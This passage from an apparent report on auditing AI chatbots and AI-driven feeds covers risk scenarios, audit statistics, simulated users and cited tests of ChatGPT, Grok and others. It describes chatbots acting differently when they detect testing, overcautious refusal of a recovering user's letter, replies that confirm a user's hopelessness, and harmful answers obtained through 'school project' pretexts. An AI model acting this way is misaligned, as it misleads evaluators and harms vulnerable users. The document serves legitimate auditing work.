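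This table shows the TikTok scenario about a young adult in a personal crisis, rewritten for ChatGPT. The last two rows add to the template.

| Part | TikTok | ChatGPT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Affected party | An individual user | An individual user |
| Characteristics | Early twenties, in a personal crisis, lingers on sad videos | Early twenties, in a personal crisis, has written about it most evenings for three weeks |
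| Harm | Sees far too many self-harm videos, and feels worse or self-harms as a result | Gets replies that confirm feelings of hopelessness, and puts off seeking help or self-harms as a result |
| Platform involvement | The recommender treats lingering as interest | The model goes along with the user's view of things, and memory carries that view into new conversations |
| Wider impact | Worse mental health among young adults | Fewer young adults in a crisis turn to other people for help |
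| What the user contributes | Watches, but doesn't search | Expresses despair, but doesn't ask about self-harm or try to get around safeguards |
| What to count | Self-harm videos per 100 videos | Conversations with at least one reply that confirms hopelessness, and such replies per conversation |

The mechanism is a conjecture, and memory might have the opposite effect. A chatbot that remembers three bad weeks could recognise a crisis that a single message wouldn't reveal. A testable hypothesis would therefore compare the two conditions:

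*After three weeks of hopeless conversations, ChatGPT will respond to the message "I can't see the point of any of this" by suggesting that the user contact another person less often if memory is on than if it is off.*

If the result were the opposite, turning off memory for people in a crisis would be a bad remedy. Even if the hypothesis were confirmed, the evidence would cover only ChatGPT's replies, not whether users put off seeking help.

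The wider impact also needs its own evidence. If most people who confide in ChatGPT would otherwise have talked to nobody, rather than to a friend, it may not be replacing much human help, although its replies could still hurt them.

As with the feed, the obvious remedy could harm someone else:

*A young adult who stopped self-harming a year ago asks ChatGPT for help with a letter telling a friend about it. ChatGPT detects the subject, gives the number of a crisis line and refuses to continue. The letter never gets written, and people in recovery learn not to mention their past.*

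A stricter filter would reduce the risk in the first scenario and increase it in this one. The support community on TikTok faced a similar problem, but its members could see that their videos had lost viewers. Someone ChatGPT refuses to help has no audience figures to compare and may assume that everyone gets the same reply. Auditors should therefore count unhelpful refusals as well as harmful replies.

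### Generative models inside a feed

Many services use generative models without offering a chatbot. A recommender can use such a model to label images, expand a search, write captions or summarise a list of items. In *Algorithmic Harms Associated with Generative Model-Augmented Recommendation Systems* (2025), Herlihy, Xi and colleagues at Pinterest classify the harms these uses could cause.

Some of these harms are familiar but have new causes. In a representational harm, the system describes people offensively or misidentifies them, as when someone looks for "plus-size dress ideas" and gets "outfits for chubby women". In a quality-of-service harm, the system works worse for some people, often because it ignores something they told it.

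Trying to prevent one of these can cause the other. When the team asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to suggest clothes for a 25-year-old stock trader, it assumed the trader was a man. A company might respond by telling the model not to mention sensitive characteristics. But when the team gave GPT-4o this kind of rule and the search "outfits for women 50+", it produced suggestions such as "comfortable yet stylish footwear options", which could be for anyone.

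Herlihy and colleagues also describe three ways a model's output can misrepresent its input. The model can invent facts, which they call hallucination. It can draw needless attention to people's identities in an attempt to sound inclusive. Or it can make something dangerous sound pleasant, which they call sanitisation. They gave GPT-4o a picture that included used syringes and told it to use a positive tone where possible. The caption didn't mention the syringes and began "Join the movement for a cleaner, healthier planet". Without that instruction, GPT-4o described the syringes accurately.

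Sanitisation could matter a great deal for the TikTok scenario. Suppose a platform identifies sad videos from captions written by an AI model that has been told to be uplifting. If the model captions a video about wanting to disappear as "finding calm after a hard day", the system that is supposed to break up runs of sad videos won't recognise it as sad. An auditor who reads only the captions will also miss the problem, so the auditor has to compare each caption with its video.

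These examples are individual outputs from a model that OpenAI has since replaced with much stronger ones, so they show what can go wrong but not how often. They are still a good source of mechanisms for new scenarios. The original template needs less adaptation here than for a chatbot because a feed still contains shared items that an auditor can count. The main addition is to state which job the generative model does, because faults in captions and ranking need different tests.

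### Grok and X

X's chatbot, Grok, can generate images on request, and Grok models also help to run X's feed. Grok didn't need 45 million users of its own to come under the DSA's strictest duties. In October 2025, while still considering what to do about ChatGPT, the Commission said that an AI model could fall under the Act as part of a service it had already designated, according to Agence Europe's *With its 120 million monthly users, ChatGPT could be included in platforms*.

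On 26 January 2026, the Commission opened an investigation into Grok and X's recommender systems. PPC Land's list of enforcement steps through August includes no preliminary findings or decision in that case. Scott and Jahangir described the investigation as still open in their review of the risk assessments that platforms published in late 2026.

One of the concerns is sexual images of people who never consented to them. A scenario might be:

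*A man asks Grok to turn a photograph of a colleague into a sexual image and posts the result on X. The For You feed shows it to people who know her. She stops using her professional account, and other women in her field stop posting photographs of themselves.*

The affected person doesn't have to use Grok, or even X. Grok makes the image and the recommender spreads it, so the platform's role in each stage needs its own measurement. Suppose people make 10,000 such requests, Grok complies with 5% of them, and users post all 500 images on X. If X removes 90% before anyone sees them, the recommender can still spread the other 50. X could truthfully report a 90% removal rate, even though Grok had made 500 images that people could also share elsewhere.

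Grok's role in ranking needs a separate scenario because the affected user may never have spoken to the chatbot. For example, Grok might mislabel a post mocking someone's suicide attempt as supportive, and the feed might then recommend it to people in crisis. Auditors can't check this in X's published code, but they can examine the content of the posts that X recommends.

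## Testing generative AI scenarios

Auditors can adapt most of the methods they use on feeds to chatbots. In place of simulated accounts, they can use simulated users who converse with the chatbot. They can scrape little because conversations are private, so they send prompts themselves and collect the replies. Users can donate chat logs as they would a viewing history, and the provider can run classifiers over real conversations. The main new problem is that a chatbot can answer the same question differently each time.

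### Asking about news and elections

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC, reports one of the largest tests based on repeated prompting. In May and June 2025, 22 public broadcasters asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity the same 30 questions in 14 languages. The questions, such as "Can Trump run for a third term?", came from real searches. Journalists rated 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant each came from.

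At least one significant problem appeared in 45% of the answers. Poor sourcing was the most common (31%), followed by inaccuracy (20%) and missing context (14%). Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, compared with between 30% and 37% for the others.

The 45% depends heavily on the choice of questions. Of the answers about whether Trump was starting a trade war, 48% had significant problems other than sourcing, compared with 9% of the answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The broadcasters also began each prompt by asking the assistant to use the broadcaster's sources where possible, and those that normally block AI companies from their websites lifted the blocks for the test, so ordinary users may have received better or worse answers.

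A chatbot's error rate should also be compared with that of search engines, which people may use instead. In August 2026, the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested both with 30 questions based on false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv that Russia had in fact shelled. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that the six chatbots handled the questions better than the four search engines. But *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) reports that the AI summaries above search results did worse.

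Election audits of chatbots date back to at least 2023, when AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics audited Microsoft's Copilot. The Reuters Institute's *How generative AI chatbots responded to questions and fact-checks* analysed 300 answers to 100 questions about the 2024 British election. In 2025, the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, tested chatbots' voting advice. Its *AP warns* (2025) reports that four chatbots put one of the same two parties first in over 56% of cases, and one chatbot did so in more than 80%.

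Reuters' *Dutch watchdog warns voters against using AI chatbots ahead of election* (2025) compared this with polls that gave the two parties 20% and 16% of the vote. Polls are a poor comparison, though. If an auditor invented one typical voter for each of the 15 parties in parliament, a perfect chatbot would recommend those two parties only 13% of the time. If all the invented voters were left-wing, a perfect chatbot might recommend the same party to most of them. The authority also compared the chatbots with two established online voting tools, which is a better test because auditors can run the tools on the same invented voters.

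None of this shows how many people ask for such advice. In a survey of over 1,000 Dutch citizens, AlgoSoc's *1 in 10 Dutch citizens are likely to ask AI* (2025) found that 10% were likely to ask for it and 77% were unlikely to. AlgoSoc extrapolated this to 1.8 million people, but that figure is a tenth of the whole population, including children. The survey also doesn't show how many people would follow the advice.

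### How many conversations are enough?

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked several chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports many reliable answers, some outdated ones and a handful of clear inconsistencies. An auditor who asks a question only once can therefore get an unrepresentative answer. Asking it several times on the same day, as well as on different days, would help to distinguish random variation from the effect of an update.

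Chance matters most when failures are rare. As an illustration, suppose ChatGPT gives a dangerous reply in one of every 1,000 conversations of a certain kind. The probability that an auditor sees no failure in n conversations is:

P(no failure) = (1 − 0.001)ⁿ

If each conversation has a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing a failure, an auditor who runs 1,000 conversations has a 37% chance of seeing no failures. The auditor needs about 3,000 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

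Even then, the auditor could learn little about how common the problem is from one failure in 3,000 conversations, because the true rate could be anywhere between about 1 in 540 and 1 in 120,000. To estimate it to within 20%, the auditor would need about 100 failures, which means 100,000 conversations. To have an 80% chance of detecting that an update had halved the rate, the auditor would need about 47,000 conversations with each version.

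These figures assume that the test conversations vary as much as real ones. Suppose instead that only 1% of the ways of expressing despair ever trigger the failure, and that those do so 10% of the time. The overall rate is still 1 in 1,000, but the auditor's chance of missing the problem depends on how the 1,000 conversations are divided:

| Test | Chance of seeing no failure |
| --- | --- |
| One wording, 1,000 times | 99% |
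| 100 wordings, 10 times each | 52% |
| 1,000 wordings, once each | 37% |

When looking for failures, it is better to try many wordings of a prompt, and to repeat a wording many times only after it has produced a failure.

### Conversations with simulated teenagers

For *Is ChatGPT a real or fake friend?*, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, invented three 13-year-olds: one depressed and suicidal, one fixated on losing weight, and one interested in drugs and alcohol. It wrote 20 prompts for each character, sent each prompt to ChatGPT 20 times, and judged 53% of the 1,200 replies harmful.

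CCDH's rate of harmful replies doesn't measure a real teenager's chance of getting one, because the replies came from only 60 prompts, all on dangerous subjects. Some harmful replies also came after testers pretended that the information was for a school project or a friend, according to FOX 29's *ChatGPT gave dangerous advice to teens in watchdog test, new report finds*. Those replies belong in a different scenario from replies to a child who asks for nothing harmful. CCDH also sent the repeated prompts through the API, the interface that software developers use, which may lack protections that OpenAI builds into the app.

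Common Sense Media, an American child-safety organisation, tested ChatGPT in the app itself, using teen accounts, in July and early August 2026. On 18 August, OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a collection of settings and safeguards for users aged 13 to 17, and the testers then sent the same prompts again. Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* covers more than 4,000 prompts in total.

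Some protections worked. ChatGPT refused explicit sexual role-play, and it encouraged teens to talk to a trusted adult more often than before. But other results got worse, according to *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (Fowler, 2026), an account from the same organisation. Where clinical reviewers thought a crisis resource was necessary, ChatGPT named a hotline in 33% of replies before the launch and 23% afterwards. Referrals to a medical or mental health professional fell from 68% to 58%.

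The drop in hotline referrals could easily be due to chance if each round had 100 replies, but this would be very unlikely with 400. Even a real drop wouldn't prove that Teen mode caused it, since OpenAI might have changed the underlying model at the same time. Sending the same prompts from adult accounts before and after the launch would provide a control.

The most disputed result concerned alerts to parents. Testers discussed suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, sometimes for as long as an hour, on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's without triggering an alert. They received four alerts in their wider testing, all on accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations. OpenAI told NPR that linked accounts take several hours to activate and that the testers hadn't waited long enough (*ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards*, 2026). Tom Siegel, who led the tests, replied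 that several accounts had been linked for longer and still triggered no alerts. Auditors should record how long the accounts had been linked before each conversation, so that readers can exclude conversations that started too early.

The alerts also suggest that an account's history can change the result, which matters for the scenario about ChatGPT's memory. Testing whether memory makes ChatGPT less likely to suggest contacting another person would require accounts with three weeks of conversations in which the user expresses hopelessness. If 200 simulated users each had one conversation an evening, the auditor would have to run 4,200 conversations before asking the test question.

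Common Sense Media also tried to trigger OpenAI's age prediction. Over a week, testers sent about 1,000 prompts from accounts registered to adults. They wrote about puberty and homework, and eventually said they were 13. ChatGPT never switched these accounts to Teen mode. The result is worrying, but it can't show how many real teenagers the system misses, because the system also uses signals such as when someone is active, which a tester in an office may not reproduce.

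Common Sense Media's institute takes money from the industry, including from makers of some products it evaluates, but says it has full editorial independence. Companies also test one another's products. *Meta Tested ChatGPT, Gemini on High-Risk Teen Prompts* (Ticong, 2026) describes reports that Meta's contractors used fake teen accounts to test rival chatbots.

### Who should play the user?

An auditor can write a fixed script for the simulated user, have a person improvise, or have another language model play the part. A fixed script is the easiest to repeat, but its next line may make no sense after an unexpected reply. If ChatGPT asks about the user's sister and the scripted user answers "So you agree nobody would miss me", the conversation no longer resembles a real one.

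A model playing the user can respond to what the chatbot wrote and hold thousands of conversations cheaply. But two test runs may then differ because the simulated users behaved differently, and a model may describe its feelings more clearly, or accept help more readily, than a person in crisis would. A sensible compromise is to fix the user's background and the few most important messages, and let the model write the rest. The auditor should keep the model's instructions and every conversation so that others can judge how realistic the user was.

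Testing only single messages would be simpler but would miss failures that develop over a conversation. *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* (Jordaan, 2026) describes audits in which chatbots were vulnerable to gradual or sympathetic questioning. In one pattern, a chatbot first rejected harmful content, then helped to legitimise it. An earlier assessment by Common Sense Media also found that ChatGPT became less safe in long conversations.

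A chatbot may also detect that it is being tested. A simulated 13-year-old who writes in perfect sentences and mentions self-harm in all 20 messages doesn't sound much like a child. The audit will underestimate the risk if the model is more careful with such users, and overestimate it if the model treats the conversation as fiction and becomes less careful. To check, the auditor could compare replies to simulated users with replies to real messages that people in similar situations have agreed to share.

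### What OpenAI can see

OpenAI has the data to estimate how often such conversations happen, and its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives those estimates and the effects of an update to GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model. Replies are "undesired" if they don't fully follow OpenAI's own guidelines.

| | Psychosis or mania | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance |
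| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weekly users showing possible signs | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Drop in undesired replies, real conversations | 65% | 65% | About 80% |
| Undesired replies in hard tests, scored by software | 73% before, 8% after | 23% before, 9% after | 50% before, 3% after |
| Drop in undesired replies in hard tests, scored by clinicians | 39% | 52% | 42% |

The suicide figure covers only explicit signs of possible planning or intent. ChatGPT had over 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15% was about 1.2 million people, according to the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress*. Not all of them received a bad reply, and some may have received good advice.

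OpenAI chose the test conversations because they were likely to produce failures, so the 9% rate of undesired replies doesn't apply to ordinary conversations. It therefore can't be multiplied by the 1.2 million to estimate how many suicidal people ChatGPT failed each week. The clinicians' results aren't directly comparable with the others, because the clinicians compared the update with an older model, GPT-4o.

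OpenAI reports that undesired replies about suicide and self-harm fell by 65% in real conversations, but it leaves out the most useful figure, which is how common they were to begin with. The rate could have fallen from 10% to 3.5%, or from 1% to 0.35%. If each of the 1.2 million people had one conversation, with one critical reply, about 42,000 of them would still get an undesired reply in the first case and 4,200 in the second.

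False alarms can also inflate the estimates of distress, just as they can for rare harmful videos. Wrongly flagging 15 users in 10,000 would by itself produce an estimate of 0.15%. OpenAI acknowledges that it must accept some false alarms to detect enough real cases, and that its estimates may change materially.

Vermeulen and Lemoine explain that vetted researchers can request such figures once OpenAI's stricter duties begin. A good first request would be the share of undesired replies in real conversations, by model version and language. They may not need the conversations themselves for that, although someone independent should check a sample.

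### Donated conversations

Researchers could use donated chat logs to study real conversations without depending on OpenAI's classifiers. The logs would show what people disclosed, how the chatbot replied and how the conversation developed. Donors could also complete a questionnaire about whether they had sought help elsewhere.

Finding enough donors would be hard. At OpenAI's rate of 0.15%, a random sample of 10,000 users would include about 15 with explicit signs of suicidal planning in a given week. Logs covering several months would include more such users, but people may delete their worst conversations or refuse to share them. Researchers could recruit through crisis services instead, but that sample would overrepresent people who sought help, and whether users seek help is the outcome in question. Chat logs can also contain private information about other people, so researchers would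 have to remove identifying details before anyone else read them.

An auditor can also replay a donated conversation to test a new model. A TikTok history can be replayed regardless of how the recommender responds, but each message a donor wrote is partly a response to the chatbot's last reply, so it may no longer fit if the new model replies differently. A safer method is to copy the conversation up to a certain point, collect one new reply and stop, then repeat this at several other points. This would test how the new model responds in a real crisis, but not whether it would have prevented the conversation from getting that far.

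### Using a model as the judge

Few auditors can afford to have experts read 3,000 conversations, so many will use another language model to judge the replies. Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* describes AI judges that the company adjusted until they agreed with an expert consensus 86% of the time. The company then found at least one factual error in about 30% of the answers to questions about news.

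An agreement rate can hide the most serious mistakes. If 5% of replies are dangerous, a judge that approves every reply agrees with the experts 95% of the time but misses every dangerous reply. The auditor therefore needs to know how many dangerous replies the judge misses and how many safe ones it flags, as with a classifier for videos. A judge built on the same model as the chatbot may also miss the same problems that the chatbot does.

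Experts are also an imperfect standard, since the clinicians who scored replies for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. When reviewers disagree, the auditor should report a range. For example, the auditor might report that 4% of replies were judged undesirable by every reviewer and 11% by at least one.

### When the model changes

In November 2025, Common Sense Media (2025) reported that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI had improved at handling explicit suicide and self-harm content but consistently failed to recognise other mental health conditions in young people. A Meta spokesperson told Education Week (2025) that the test took place before the company introduced important updates.

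This may well have been true, but a company that updates its chatbot every few weeks could say it about almost any audit. The best answer is to repeat the test. The BBC repeated its test of chatbots' news answers and found that the share with significant problems had fallen from 51% to 37%. A company that thinks an update has fixed the problem could also run the auditor's test on both versions and publish the results.

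Auditors should also keep some prompts secret, because a developer could train a new model on the published ones. If the new model improves only on the published prompts, it has probably learned to handle those prompts without becoming much safer.

### What outsiders can test

Outsiders can test scenarios about a chatbot's replies if they can recreate the situation and the failure is common enough. They need other evidence to find out how often the situation arises or what people do afterwards.

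| Scenario | What an outsider can test | What else the auditor needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT confirms a user's hopelessness | Replies to simulated users, with and without memory | OpenAI's count of similar conversations; research on whether users put off seeking help |
| ChatGPT refuses to help someone in recovery write a letter | Refusals across many wordings | Donated logs or OpenAI's data on how often this happens |
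| A parent gets no alert about a child in danger | Alerts on linked test accounts | OpenAI's records of missed alerts in real families |
| A chatbot steers voters towards two parties | Advice to invented voters, compared with voting tools | Surveys of how many people ask for advice and follow it |
| A user who hates her body sees an advertisement for a diet product | Advertisements in test conversations, and OpenAI's public advertising archive once the DSA requires one | OpenAI's data on who saw the advertisement and why |
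| Grok makes a sexual image of someone's colleague | Grok's response to photographs of adults who agreed to the test | X's count of requests and images |

Outside tests can also make provider data more useful. OpenAI's classifiers find only what its staff designed them to detect. Suppose an auditor discovers that ChatGPT agrees with a particular expression of hopelessness in 10% of test conversations. A vetted researcher could then ask OpenAI how many real conversations contain similar expressions. If there were 50,000 a month, that would suggest ChatGPT agrees in about 5,000 of them, and clinicians could check the estimate by reading a random sample.
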